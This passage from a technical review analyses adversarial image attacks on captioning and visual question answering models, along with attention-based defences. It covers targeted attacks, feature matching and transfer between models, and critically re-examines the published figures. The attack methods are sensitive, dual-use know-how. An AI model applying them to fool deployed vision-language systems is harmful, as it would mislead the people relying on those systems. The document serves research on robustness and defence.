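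The captions about the flag and the large white building may simply describe the original photograph. To interpret the 99.66% fairly, we would need to know how many unaltered photographs already pass the loose test for each target, which Xu and colleagues don't report. With five chances per photograph and a target as common as a window on a building, some probably pass. The 99 successes out of 100 on Gold are better evidence, because those targets were unrelated to the photographs.

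The boxes hardly changed. In one altered photograph DenseCap still found the plates, but it labelled them all "a window on a building". Xu and colleagues also altered a single photograph in several ways, each with a different target caption. In four versions the top regions still surrounded the same tree, but its descriptions changed with the target.

### Attention maps

Attention is a softer way to select regions, and an attack can interfere with it directly. Xu and colleagues compared the attention maps of MCB and N2NMN before and after the attack for three photographs from their VQA set. In one, the attack moved both systems' attention from a stop sign to a street sign, and they answered that the traffic sign was a one-way sign. Xu and colleagues suggest that the street sign drew attention because it is a long metal rectangle, like a one-way sign. In another photograph, attention moved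 from rail tracks to windows that resembled those of a bus.

These examples come from a qualitative study, so they don't show how often attention moves or whether the move causes the wrong answer. The attack's loss includes only the answer and the size of the change to the photograph. The attack can therefore raise the target answer's probability by moving the attention weights, by changing the features in the region the system already attends to, or both. To separate these effects, a researcher could combine the altered photograph's features with the original's attention weights and see which answer the system gives. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

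Later measurements confirm that attacks often shift attention maps. *Induced Attention Invariance*, a 2019 workshop paper by Sharma, Kalra and Morency, compared maps before and after untargeted attacks on three VQA systems. The attacks made the maps less correlated with the originals and spread the weight over more of the image. *Attention, Please! Adversarial Defense via Attention Rectification and Preservation* (Wu, Sang and colleagues, 2018) had found the same two changes in image classifiers.

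### Using the victim's attention map to place the noise

If a system depends mainly on the regions it attends to, an attacker might save effort by altering only those regions. *Attend and Attack*, a 2018 workshop paper by Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, presented an attack based on this idea. It targeted Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, a VQA system with soft attention, and the attacker had white-box access.

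The attack trains a second network to produce the noise. The victim model first computes its attention weights for the photograph and the question, and multiplies the image features by them. The second network enlarges these weighted features, a 14 × 14 grid, through four layers into a 448 × 448 pixel noise map. Training keeps the victim model's parameters fixed and minimizes the size of the noise minus *λ* times the victim model's loss on the correct answer.

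The attack is untargeted, since this loss only pushes the system away from the correct answer. The paper uses "more targeted" to describe where its attacks place the noise. In one example, the answer to "what kind of flowers are in the vase?" changed from roses to sunflower, which the attacker had not chosen.

Sharma and colleagues also proposed a metric, the attack effectiveness to noise ratio (ENR). It divides the relative drop in accuracy by the noise, measured as the mean squared change per pixel value. The attack lowered the victim's accuracy from 61.1% to 33.4%, a relative drop of 0.454. The noise was 0.0048, which gives an ENR of 94.58.

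| Attack | Accuracy afterwards | Relative drop | ENR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 47.9% | 0.216 | 0.315 |
| I-FGSM | 40.8% | 0.332 | 0.482 |
| C&W | 48.9% | 0.199 | 0.996 |
| Attend and Attack | 33.4% | 0.454 | 94.58 |

The ENR is 95 times that of C&W, but only a factor of 2.3 comes from the larger drop in accuracy. The rest comes from the noise, which was almost 0.2 for C&W. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper's constraints imply, 0.2 is an RMS change of about 114 grey levels, which would ruin a photograph. The paper gives about 0.68 for the FGSM attacks. Ordinary photographs can't change that much, because a mid-grey value can move by at most 0.5. Either the noise is on some other scale or the paper defines it incorrectly.

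The C&W attack also seems to have been poorly tuned, since it caused a relative drop of only 0.199. Xu and colleagues had used C&W to force chosen answers on MCB and N2NMN for more than 94% of their targets, which is harder than causing any wrong answer, although they attacked different systems. There is no test of the same noise network without the attention weights, so the advantage may come from training a network to produce noise and not from attention.

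The attack's effect varied by question type. Accuracy fell from 62.3% to 12.8% on colour questions, but only from 31.7% to 30.9% on counting questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that counting questions are much harder to attack. However, another attack, I-FGSM, lowered accuracy on them to 24.3%, so much of the difficulty was specific to the first attack. The breakdown is only a rough guide, because no single mix of question types can reproduce the paper's overall accuracies.

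Attackers of multimodal language models still use attention. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, use an open model's attention map to decide which image regions to alter first. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack that changes the model's attention, by requiring its attention to the image to be at least a set multiple of its attention to the question.

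### Training attention maps to stay stable

If moving the attention map helps an attacker, a map that stays in place might be a defence. Sharma and colleagues tested this in their 2019 paper by adding a penalty to the training loss of VQA systems:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_I\, \mathbb{E}_A \left\lVert \frac{\partial A}{\partial I} \right\rVert^2$$

Here *L* is the ordinary loss and *A* the attention scores before the softmax. The penalty is the average squared gradient of these scores with respect to the pixels. For a small change, a score shifts by at most the size of its gradient times the size of the change. If the gradient has size 2 and the change has size 0.5, the score can move by about 1, enough to multiply one region's weight relative to another's by about 2.72. Halving the gradient limits this factor to about 1.65.

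They trained three VQA systems with and without the penalty and attacked them with FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM that accumulates gradients from earlier steps:

| System | Penalty | Accuracy without attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | No | 60.1 | 48.0 | 40.3 | 41.5 | 28.0 |
| | Yes | 59.3 | 54.5 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 12.1 |
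| Attention on Attention | No | 64.5 | 50.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 | 24.9 |
| | Yes | 63.8 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 11.8 |
| Bilinear Attention Network | No | 70.1 | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 18.2 |
| | Yes | 69.5 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 8.4 |

All figures are percentages. The success rate is the relative drop in accuracy, averaged over the three attacks. The penalty roughly halved the success rate for every system and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

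Sharma and colleagues did not test the defence against an attack designed to get around it. All three attacks they used follow the gradient of the ordinary loss. An attacker who knew of the penalty could leave the attention map alone and change the features inside the attended region, which the penalty doesn't protect. The paper also has no results for targeted attacks, C&W or Attend and Attack, whose development two of the researchers had led the year before. It doesn't give the perturbation size either.

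The attacks were weak even without the defence. The strongest reduced the accuracy of Show, Ask, Attend and Answer to 40.3%, about two thirds of its normal level. The defence halved the effect of these attacks, but that is little evidence of how well it would work against an attack like Xu and colleagues', which could run for 1,000 steps towards a chosen answer.

Later work on attention has used stronger tests. *QUEST* (2026) introduces a different attention formula for image classifiers and reports that it is more robust than standard attention, not only under FGSM but also under PGD and AutoAttack (an ensemble of four attacks).

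Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, applied the idea of stable attention to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They computed an attention map by comparing each part of the image with the text of the correct label. Unlike the 2019 defence, their method trained the model on adversarial images. It fine-tuned CLIP with one penalty for any difference between the altered image's map and the original model's map of the clean image, and another for changes to the maps of clean images. They reported a 9.58% improvement in accuracy under attack over the best earlier method.

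A newer comparison found a smaller advantage. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with several defences and allowed attacks to change each pixel value by at most 2 grey levels. These are the average accuracies over 16 datasets:

| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
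| None | 65.60% | 0.35% |
| Fine-tuning on adversarial images (TeCoA) | 49.20% | 26.33% |
| The same, with stable attention maps (TGA-ZSR) | 52.57% | 29.32% |
| Keeping the image features stable (FARE) | 57.09% | 29.34% |

Most of the robustness comes from training on adversarial images. Stable attention maps are associated with about three more points. Keeping the features stable works just as well under attack and preserves more accuracy on clean images. Cui and colleagues compared these methods with their own defence, which reached 35.09%, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour FARE over TGA-ZSR.

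### Modular design

N2NMN belongs to a family of systems that began with *Neural Module Networks* (2015). These systems combine modules, which are small networks that each do one task. To answer "What is the object on the refrigerator?", an example from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), the system first has to find the refrigerator and then identify the object. Xu and colleagues thought that building a new network for each type of question might give some protection against attacks.

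N2NMN selects its modules according to the question, which the attacker chooses in advance. Since the attacker then alters only the image, the layout stays the same throughout the attack, and the attacker can compute gradients through the assembled network as through any other. The modules also process CNN features, which the attacker can change by altering the image.

On Gold, the attack always succeeded against both MCB and N2NMN, and N2NMN's confidence in the false answers was only slightly lower than MCB's. On VQA-A, which has 6,000 question-answer pairs, the difference in confidence was much larger. Xu and colleagues conclude that N2NMN is somewhat more robust. The success rates don't support this, because the attack's average success rate was slightly higher against N2NMN, at 95.3% compared with 94.9% for MCB. The rate was higher for N2NMN on three of the five photographs and lower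 on the other two.

The difference in confidence is also hard to interpret, because runs that take longer to reach the target tend to end with lower probabilities. It may only reflect that N2NMN takes more steps to fool, which is modest resistance, but the attacker still gets the chosen answer.

Xu and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to N2NMN's stronger language prior, its tendency to give answers that fit the question whatever the image shows. They think its question-specific modules filter out more irrelevant answers than MCB's fixed network does. This would make some target answers harder to force on N2NMN, but it wouldn't protect against a plausible false answer, which is what an attacker usually wants. The language prior is also a weakness in ordinary use, since a system that relies less on the image is more likely to miss what is there.

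The comparison doesn't show whether the modules made a difference, because MCB's additional training data could by itself have given it a wider range of answers. A better test would train a modular and a non-modular system on the same data with the same image features. Interest in modular design has since declined, as the survey *Vision-Language Pre-training* (2022) notes.

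## Which captions and answers could not be forced?

Earlier research had found that an attacker with white-box access could make an image classifier give almost any label to any picture. The attack on VQA systems was nearly as successful when the target answer suited the question, but it usually failed when the answer made no sense. For example, none of the attacks Xiaojun Xu and colleagues tried could make MCB answer "partly" to the question "What animal is next to the man?"

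After the attack, MCB's most probable answers were "yes" (4.2%), "middle" (4.1%), "on wall" (4.0%), "left" (3.1%) and "background" (2.5%). None of these names an animal, so the attack made MCB give a nonsensical answer, but not the one the attacker wanted.

### Answers that do not fit the question

To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues built a test set called Non-Sense. They took 100 questions of five types, which began with "What color", "What animal", "Is", "How many" or "Where". They then gave each question a target answer that belonged to a different type. "Silver", for instance, answers a "What color" question but not a "How many" question. They tried every target on the five photographs from VQA-A, which makes 500 attacks per system and method:

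| System | New attack | C&W |
|---|---|---|
| MCB | 7.8% (39 of 500) | 6.8% (34) |
| N2NMN | 4.6% (23) | 3.8% (19) |

About 95% of the attacks on VQA-A had succeeded with the same five photographs, so the photographs cannot explain the low rates. The choice of photograph still made some difference, because none of the counts is a multiple of five. All of them would be if each question-answer pair either worked on all five photographs or failed on all five.

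A poor fit between question and answer doesn't explain every failure. In VQA-B, the attack on each system failed for only one of the ten question-answer pairs, but it failed on all 5,000 photographs. MCB never gave the sensible answer "playing wii" when asked why a girl was holding something in each hand in the middle of a room. N2NMN never answered "japan" when asked "Who manufactured this plane?" Each system gave the answer that couldn't be forced from the other every time, so the obstacle was in the particular system and not in the meaning of the words.

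Both pairs were among the five that Xu and colleagues chose because they were rare in the training data. The targets that failed in VQA-A also tended to be rare. For example, the target answer "navy" to the question "Why is the man wearing a head covering?" failed on all five photographs with both systems. The systems answered "yes" for most of the altered photographs, and N2NMN answered "military" for one.

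### How often a system gives an answer

VQA systems of this period relied heavily on the wording of the question. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) describes how they learned typical answers for each type of question, such as "white" for "What color is the …", and gave them regardless of the image. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) cites an earlier finding that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time.

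Xu and colleagues tested whether this language prior also determines which answers an attacker can force. They asked each system "What sport is this?" for 5,000 unaltered photographs and counted how often it gave each answer. Then they tried to force each answer in turn on one photograph. They succeeded with every answer the system had given at least once, always with a probability above about 0.1. Answers the system gave more often tended to reach higher probabilities, though the relationship was loose.

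N2NMN gave fewer different answers than MCB, and many of MCB's answers had nothing to do with sport. Xu and colleagues infer that an attacker has fewer possible targets with N2NMN. This assumes that an attacker cannot force an answer the system never gives on its own, but their plots include only answers that appeared at least once. The test also covers only one question and one photograph.

### A toy model of the language prior

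A toy model with invented numbers shows how a question can put an answer out of reach. Suppose that each answer's score is the sum of two parts. The question part is fixed once the attacker has chosen the question. The image part depends on the photograph but always stays between −6 and 6. For "What animal is next to the man?", the scores might be:

| Answer | Question part | Score, original photograph | Score, target "sheep" | Score, target "partly" |
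|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 5 | 8 | −1 | −1 |
| sheep | 3 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| yes | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| partly | −10 | −10 | −10 | −4 |

An attacker can easily force "sheep" by raising its image part to 6 and lowering that of "dog" to −6. The same approach fails for "partly", because its question part is 15 below that of "dog". Raising the image part of "partly" and lowering that of "dog" can each make up at most 6, or 12 in total.

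The failed attack also leaves "dog", "sheep" and "yes" tied at about 33% probability each, while "partly" has 1.6%. The attack always works against whichever answer is leading, so it tends to even out the probabilities of the top answers. In a system with 3,000 answers, many more can end up nearly tied, which would explain why MCB's top answer had a probability of only 4.2%.

The model also explains why the system's confidence in a forced answer is related to how common that answer is. An answer with a high question part needs little support from the image, so the system gives it for many ordinary photographs, and an attacker can easily raise its score further. An image classifier receives no question that could put some labels at a disadvantage from the start.

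Real systems don't simply add the two parts. MCB, described in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park and colleagues, 2016), multiplies image features by question features. It then rescales the resulting vector of 16,000 numbers to a length of 1, and a final layer computes the 3,000 answer scores from it. Because the length is fixed, each score can vary only within a limited range, however extreme the image features are. The question part in the toy model corresponds to an answer's average score for that question over many photographs, and the image part corresponds to how far the score for one photograph differs from that average.

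N2NMN also uses multiplication. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) describes a module that multiplies each feature from the attended part of the image by a number computed from the question. If that number is 0.01, raising the feature by 10 changes the product by only 0.1. The question can therefore nearly remove the effect of the features that an unsuitable answer would need.

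The toy model makes the attack easier in one respect, because the attacker can change each answer's image part separately. In MCB and N2NMN, all the scores come from the same image features, so raising one answer's score usually changes others too. Multimodal language models, which compose their answers freely, may or may not have a similar limit.

### Captions the model already writes

Chen and colleagues reasoned that a captioner could not produce a passive sentence if its training data contained none, and they didn't want such cases to count as failures of the attack. So they took their targets and keywords from the captioner's own descriptions of other photographs, as Yan Xu and colleagues later did.

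Every target was a caption that the captioner had already written for another photograph, so at least one image was known to produce it. The attack only had to find another such image close to the photograph being altered. The 95.8% success rate therefore measures how often a small change can make the captioner write a sentence it already produces for some other image. It doesn't show how often an attacker could force a sentence they wrote themselves. Taking targets from the captions of random photographs also favours sentences that the captioner writes often.

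The VQA tests covered a broader range of targets, because they used answers that people had written, including ones the systems might never give. The targets for DenseCap came from the captions in Visual Genome, and the attack sometimes produced captions that matched only the general idea of the target. With the target "a key on a keyboard", DenseCap's captions included "a keyboard on a keyboard" and "a white and black keyboard". With "this is an outside scene", they included "a scene outside" and "picture taken during the day".

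### Passive sentences and attributive clauses

Yan Xu and colleagues tried sentence styles that are uncommon in the training captions, most of which are in the active voice. Their EM attack could make Show-Attend-and-Tell produce a passive sentence, but Show-and-Tell and SCST still produced active ones. None of the three produced a target with an attributive clause, such as "that barks" in "a dog that barks". They concluded that captioners are not flexible enough to vary their style as people do.

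They call this a simple test and give one example of each style instead of success rates. EM had forced only 44.0% of ordinary captions on Show-and-Tell, so another failure there is weak evidence about grammar. Failures on the other two captioners are more informative because EM had forced more than 99% of ordinary captions on them.

There is also direct evidence that Show-and-Tell can write an attributive clause. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it described one unaltered photograph as "A cake that is sitting on a table" and another as "A bus is parked on the side of the street". The second caption has the form of a passive, though "parked" is arguably an adjective here. Chen and colleagues used a separately trained copy, so the one that Yan Xu and colleagues attacked may have behaved differently. But the design doesn't rule out such clauses, and a few failed targets aren't enough to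 conclude that a captioner can't produce a whole grammatical form.

### Ungrammatical captions from untargeted attacks

Yan Xu and colleagues also ran an untargeted attack on Show-Attend-and-Tell. It minimizes

$$\log P(S_0 \mid I+\delta) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$$

where *S*<sub>0</sub> is the caption of the unaltered photograph. In both of their published examples, the new caption was ungrammatical and meaningless.

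They explain this by comparing captioners with classifiers. A classifier that moves away from one label always arrives at another valid label, but a captioner that moves away from a meaningful caption can easily end up with nonsense, because a huge number of meaningless word sequences surround that caption. They therefore saw no point in counting how often the untargeted attack succeeded. They also inferred that captioners had not learned the grammar of natural language very well.

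The evidence does not fully support the second inference. The attack's loss falls whenever the original caption becomes less probable, whether or not the new caption is grammatical. It can also keep falling after the caption has changed, since the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. The attack may therefore push the image features far from those of any real photograph. The decoder learned to choose each word from both the image features and the earlier words, so ungrammatical output shows that it can fail to produce grammatical captions when the features are unfamiliar. It may still produce grammatical captions for ordinary photographs.

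The keyword attacks support this milder reading. They also used altered images and left most of the caption's words unspecified, yet the published captions are fluent. An attack with the keywords "tub", "bathroom" and "sink" made the model caption a photograph of a bus as "A bathroom with a sink, toilet and tub".

The untargeted results are consistent with the difficulty of forcing nonsensical VQA answers. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any of a vast number of meaningless captions, while the attack on MCB had to produce one particular answer. The failed attempt to force "partly" also produced a nonsensical answer, "yes".

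### Does a failed attack show a real limit?

An attack can fail because no suitable image exists or because the optimizer didn't find it. The second case certainly occurs. When Yan Xu and colleagues ran their two methods on the same copy of Show-and-Tell with the same 5,000 targets, the SVM succeeded on 50.0% and EM on 71.3%. For at least 21% of the targets, then, a suitable image existed that the SVM didn't find.

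Xiaojun Xu and colleagues took several precautions against this kind of mistake. They restarted the attack from different random noise and also ran C&W. When both failed on a pair in VQA-A, they tried other attack methods, which also failed. In VQA-B, they tried the two hard pairs starting from 5,000 different photographs. An unlucky starting point is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

C&W is a weaker check than it seems because, for a target that never becomes the top answer, it follows almost the same gradient as the new attack, apart from the penalty on the size of the change. Both attacks can therefore fail for the same reason. The pixel limit of 20 grey levels may also have contributed to the failure, along with the language prior, since a larger change might have produced "partly".

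A researcher could separate these explanations by optimizing the CNN features directly instead of the image. If some set of features made MCB answer "partly", the language prior alone would not rule the answer out. A failed search would strengthen the case for a real limit, because the optimizer would not have to work through a deep CNN or stay within a pixel bound. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

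A proof would have to cover every allowed image, including those the optimizer never visits. MCB's final layer offers a place to start. Let *w<sub>t</sub>* and *b<sub>t</sub>* be the weights and the constant with which this layer computes the score *z<sub>t</sub>* of the target, and let *w<sub>r</sub>* and *b<sub>r</sub>* be those for the score *z<sub>r</sub>* of a rival answer. Since the layer's input always has length 1,

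$$z_t - z_r \;\leq\; \lVert w_t - w_r \rVert + b_t - b_r$$

If the target's and rival's weights differ by a vector of length 9 and the target's constant is 12 lower, the target always scores at least 3 less than the rival, so no image could force it. But this bound covers all questions, so it can only rule out answers that MCB never gives to any question. Proving that "partly" is impossible for one particular question would need a tighter bound, over only the final-layer inputs that allowed images can produce with that question.

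Proving that a captioner with greedy decoding cannot be forced to produce a target caption would require showing that, on every allowed image, at least one target word is less probable than another word at its position, given the target's earlier words. This would not be enough for beam search, because a sentence can have the highest total probability even if one of its words is not the most probable at its position.

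## Did the altered images fool models the attacker had not inspected?

Nearly all the attacks described so far need the victim model's weights. Without them, an attacker has to alter the image using a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the victim. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers tested whether attacks transferred in this way between captioners and VQA systems, and reported transfer rates from zero to 79%. Much of the difference comes from how strictly they defined success, how large a change they allowed and whether the surrogate and victim used the same CNN.

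### From Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs to try to make Show-and-Tell produce target captions, then gave the successful images to Show-Attend-and-Tell. Both captioners used Inception-v3, but fine-tuning had given the two copies different weights. For one altered photograph of a bathroom, Show-and-Tell produced the target caption, "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell produced "A man on a surfboard in the air".

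To give credit for near misses like this one, they made three comparisons using BLEU, METEOR and a related score:

- They compared Show-Attend-and-Tell's captions for the original and altered photographs. A low score means that the caption changed.
- They compared its caption for the altered photograph with the target. A high score means that the caption changed in the way the attacker wanted.
- They compared the two captioners' captions for the unaltered photographs. This score gives a realistic ceiling, because two captioners often use different words for the same scene.

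The ceiling was a BLEU-4 of about 0.35. These are some of the BLEU-4 scores for the altered images, where *c* is the weight on the attack loss and *κ* is the lead required by the margin loss:

| Loss | *c* | *κ* | Score with the original caption | Score with the target | Average norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 10 | – | 0.280 | 0.101 | 2.43 |
| Log-probability | 1,000 | – | 0.095 | 0.207 | 10.88 |
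| Margin | 10 | 1 | 0.203 | 0.109 | 3.27 |
| Margin | 1,000 | 1 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 4.47 |
| Margin | 1,000 | 5 | 0.068 | 0.240 | 10.95 |
| Margin | 1,000 | 10 | 0.066 | 0.245 | 21.78 |

At *c* = 10, the captions were still closer to the original than to the target. A larger *c* or *κ* improved transfer. A word that leads by 10 logits on Show-and-Tell can lose much of that lead on the second captioner and still come first.

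At the strongest setting, the score with the target is 0.245, which is 30% below the ceiling of 0.352, though Chen and colleagues call it "close to" the ceiling and conclude that the perturbations transfer easily. Captions of unrelated scenes still share some words, so the baseline for comparison should be above zero. The score of 0.066 with the original captions is a rough estimate of that baseline, since the captions produced at this setting had little to do with the original photographs. On this scale, 0.245 is 63% of the way from unrelated captions to the ceiling, and BLEU-1 and METEOR give almost the same figure. The averages are consistent with about two thirds of the images transferring fully and the rest failing, or with most transferring in part.

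Transfer also required a larger change to the image. A norm of 21.78 is an RMS change of about 5.4 grey levels, ten times the 0.54 that was enough to control Show-and-Tell itself. Roughly doubling the norm from 10.95 to 21.78 made little difference to the score, which was already 0.240 at the lower norm (*κ* = 5).

The margin loss transferred better than the log-probability loss. Chen and colleagues compare the log-probability loss with the margin loss at *κ* = 10, which made changes to the images that were twice as large. A comparison at *κ* = 5 is fairer because the changes have nearly equal norms, and the margin loss still transferred better, at 0.240 to 0.207.

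They also tried a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, with *c* = 10,000 and *κ* = 10. The average norm was 38.01, or about 9.4 grey levels. They report a BLEU-4 of 0.440 between "the original and transferred adversarial captions", presumably the captions the two captioners gave the altered images. They give no ceiling for this pair, so it is hard to tell how complete the transfer was. They infer from these tests that the choice of CNN has little effect on robustness, but they don't specify which CNN NeuralTalk2 used, and the other two captioners shared one.

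### Why almost no captions transferred word for word

Yan Xu, Wu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the supplement to *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning*. They tested transfer in all six directions among Show-and-Tell, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, and counted a success only if the second captioner wrote the target word for word. The highest rate was 2.34%, when SCST captioned images that EM had altered using Show-Attend-and-Tell. In the other five directions, neither EM nor the SVM exceeded 0.23%.

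Exact match is a strict test of transfer, under which "A man on a surfboard in the air" counts as a failure. Yan Xu and colleagues don't report how often their three captioners agreed exactly on unaltered photographs, so the highest match rate one could expect is unknown. Still, most of the captions weren't close to the target. In those five directions, the second captioner reproduced only 17 to 20% of the target's words on average. If a ten-word target begins with "a", as most captions do, matching that word alone scores 10%.

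The attack settings explain more of the disagreement. For complete captions, EM with Yan Xu and colleagues' *λ* = 0.1 is equivalent to the log-probability loss at *c* = 10, apart from any difference in the scale of the pixel values. Chen and colleagues' images also transferred poorly at *c* = 10 (first row of the table above). The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and only Chen and colleagues tried the larger changes that made transfer work.

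Transfer was best from Show-Attend-and-Tell to SCST, possibly because both used ResNet-101. But the transfer rate from SCST to Show-Attend-and-Tell was only 0.13% with EM, so two captioners with the same CNN design can still respond very differently.

### From one VQA system to another

Targeted answers transferred far better between VQA systems. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues used their Gold set, which pairs photographs with plausible wrong answers, to make 100 altered images for each of two systems, MCB and N2NMN. Of the images made for MCB, 79 also fooled N2NMN, and 60 of those made for N2NMN also fooled MCB.

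This was surprising, because an earlier study by Liu and colleagues had found that almost no targeted images transferred from one image classifier to another. Xu and colleagues attribute their result to the image features, which both systems extract with the same pretrained ResNet-152. An image that changes the features for MCB therefore changes them for N2NMN too, and whether the attack transfers depends on how similarly the rest of each system processes those features.

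They say the result makes black-box attacks possible, but the attacker in this test already has the most important part of the victim model, its CNN. The result applies to an unknown system only if the attacker can guess which CNN it uses and its designers haven't fine-tuned that CNN.

They don't explain why transfer worked better from MCB. The attack may have made MCB slightly more confident in its false answers than it made N2NMN. This would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that a larger lead improves transfer, but nobody tested this explanation on these systems.

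### Why changing the class label was not enough

Although sharing a CNN helps this much, attacking the CNN alone usually failed. When Chen and colleagues tried it with I-FGSM and C&W, at most 34.5% of the images produced even a loosely related word in Show-and-Tell's caption. Both methods changed the images more, on average, than the attack that forced whole sentences. The average norm was 15.596 for I-FGSM, seven times that of the whole-sentence attack, and 2.870 for C&W, which was set to require a lead of 10 logits.

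An attack may change an image's label while changing its features only slightly. Inception-v3 represents a photograph as 2,048 numbers and computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that turning a street's features into a bathroom's means changing each number by 1, a total distance of √2,048, or about 45. If the label changes after a move of 3, the features have covered less than 7% of that distance, even if they moved straight towards the bathroom's.

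A better approach is to match the features themselves. Write a captioner as *g*(*f*(*I*)), where the CNN *f* computes features and the decoder *g* turns them into a sentence. If an altered image *I′* has exactly the same features as a guide image *I<sub>g</sub>*, then

$$f(I') = f(I_g) \;\Rightarrow\; g(f(I')) = g(f(I_g))$$

for every deterministic decoder *g*. The attacker therefore needs the CNN's weights but not the decoder's. The same argument covers VQA, where *g* also takes a question. The attacker chooses a guide image instead of a sentence, and the target is whatever the victim writes about that image.

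### Where feature matching came from

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, introduced feature matching for image classifiers. Earlier attacks had aimed at a wrong label, while theirs made the internal layers of the network respond as they would to another natural image. As *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out, they solved

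$$\min_{I'}\; \lVert \phi_k(I') - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I' - I \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

where *φ<sub>k</sub>* gives the features at layer *k*, and *ε* limits the change to any pixel value. The attacker chooses a guide image and a layer and needs no target label. To check the result, Sabour and colleagues converted the altered features back into pictures. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), these pictures resembled the guide image.

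*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) describes a similar method, which can also move an image's features towards an arbitrary vector that doesn't come from any real image.

### Mimic and Fool

Chaturvedi and Garain applied the idea to captioning and VQA in *Mimic and Fool*. The basic version makes an image of noise produce the caption of a real photograph, whereas the usual aim is to make a photograph produce a false caption. The attack starts from a black image and changes it to minimize the average squared difference between its features and the photograph's. Because there is no limit on how much the pixels can change, this is a clean test of the argument that matching the features is enough.

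A second version, One Image Many Outputs, is closer to the usual attack. It starts from a fixed photograph of food in a container and changes that photograph's features to match those of 1,000 others. It uses fewer steps and a lower learning rate to keep the change small.

Chaturvedi and Garain counted an attack as successful only if the victim model gave the altered image exactly the same caption or answer as the target photograph. They also ran earlier attacks, starting from the same photograph of food. The table includes whichever of EM and the SVM was more successful on Show-Attend-and-Tell. Its RMS changes, in grey levels, are approximate conversions of the average signal-to-noise ratios in their paper.

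| Victim | CNN | From black | From the food photograph | RMS change | Attack on the output | RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | Inception-v3 | 74.0% | 56.9% | 16.5 | Show-and-Fool, 95.1% | 0.6 |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | VGG-16 | 81.0% | 50.3% | 12.6 | SVM, 82.1% | 2.0 |
| N2NMN | ResNet-152 | 87.1% | 72.8% | 10.6 | Xu and colleagues, 100% | 5.2 |

The success rates against the captioners are high for an attack that ignores the decoder, since a caption has to match in every word to count as a success. Captions that failed were usually still similar. Show-and-Tell's failed captions for the images that started from black had an average BLEU-1 of 0.597.

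Even with no restriction on the pixels, 26% of the images failed to reproduce Show-and-Tell's caption exactly. Equal features guarantee equal captions, but the optimizer only makes the features nearly equal, and a small remaining difference can change a word.

When the attacks started from the food photograph, feature matching succeeded less often than the attacks on the output and changed the image far more. On Show-and-Tell, its RMS change was about 27 times that of Show-and-Fool. Chaturvedi and Garain say that attacks on the output can exploit weaknesses in the decoder as well as the encoder and can stop as soon as the victim gives the output the attacker wants. Feature matching has to reproduce the whole feature vector, including parts that don't affect the caption. The added noise, which they describe as minimal, was 16.5 grey levels, not far below the limit of 20 in the VQA attack by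 Xiaojun Xu and colleagues.

The main advantage of feature matching is speed. On Show-and-Tell it took 7.6 seconds per image, compared with 178 for Show-and-Fool. On N2NMN it took 36.5 seconds per photograph, regardless of the number of questions, while the attack of Xu and colleagues took 8.8 seconds per question. Feature matching is faster on N2NMN only when the attacker asks five or more questions about the same photograph.

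Feature matching fooled i-RevNet, a CNN that might be expected to resist it because it discards less information. i-RevNet is an invertible image classifier that gives every image a different feature vector, so no altered image can match another image's features exactly. For each of 100 photographs, Chaturvedi and Garain tried to alter a photograph from another class to imitate it. i-RevNet gave the altered image the class of the imitated photograph 86% of the time when each pixel value could change by at most 2 grey levels, and every time when the limit was 10. Nearly equal features were enough to produce the imitated photograph's class, though a class label is easier to reproduce than a caption.

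### What happened when the CNNs differed

Chaturvedi and Garain also tested transfer between captioners with different CNNs, Inception-v3 in Show-and-Tell and VGG-16 in Show-Attend-and-Tell. They had altered the food photograph in 1,000 ways to make Show-and-Tell produce the captions of 1,000 different scenes. Show-Attend-and-Tell gave these images only 15 different captions, all of which fitted the food photograph. The images made for Show-Attend-and-Tell got 82 different captions from Show-and-Tell, but only 32 of the 1,000 images got a caption that didn't fit the food.

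The attacks on the output did no better. Show-and-Fool's images produced 11 different captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell. On Show-and-Tell, the images made with EM produced three and those made with the SVM produced five. All of these captions fitted the food photograph too.

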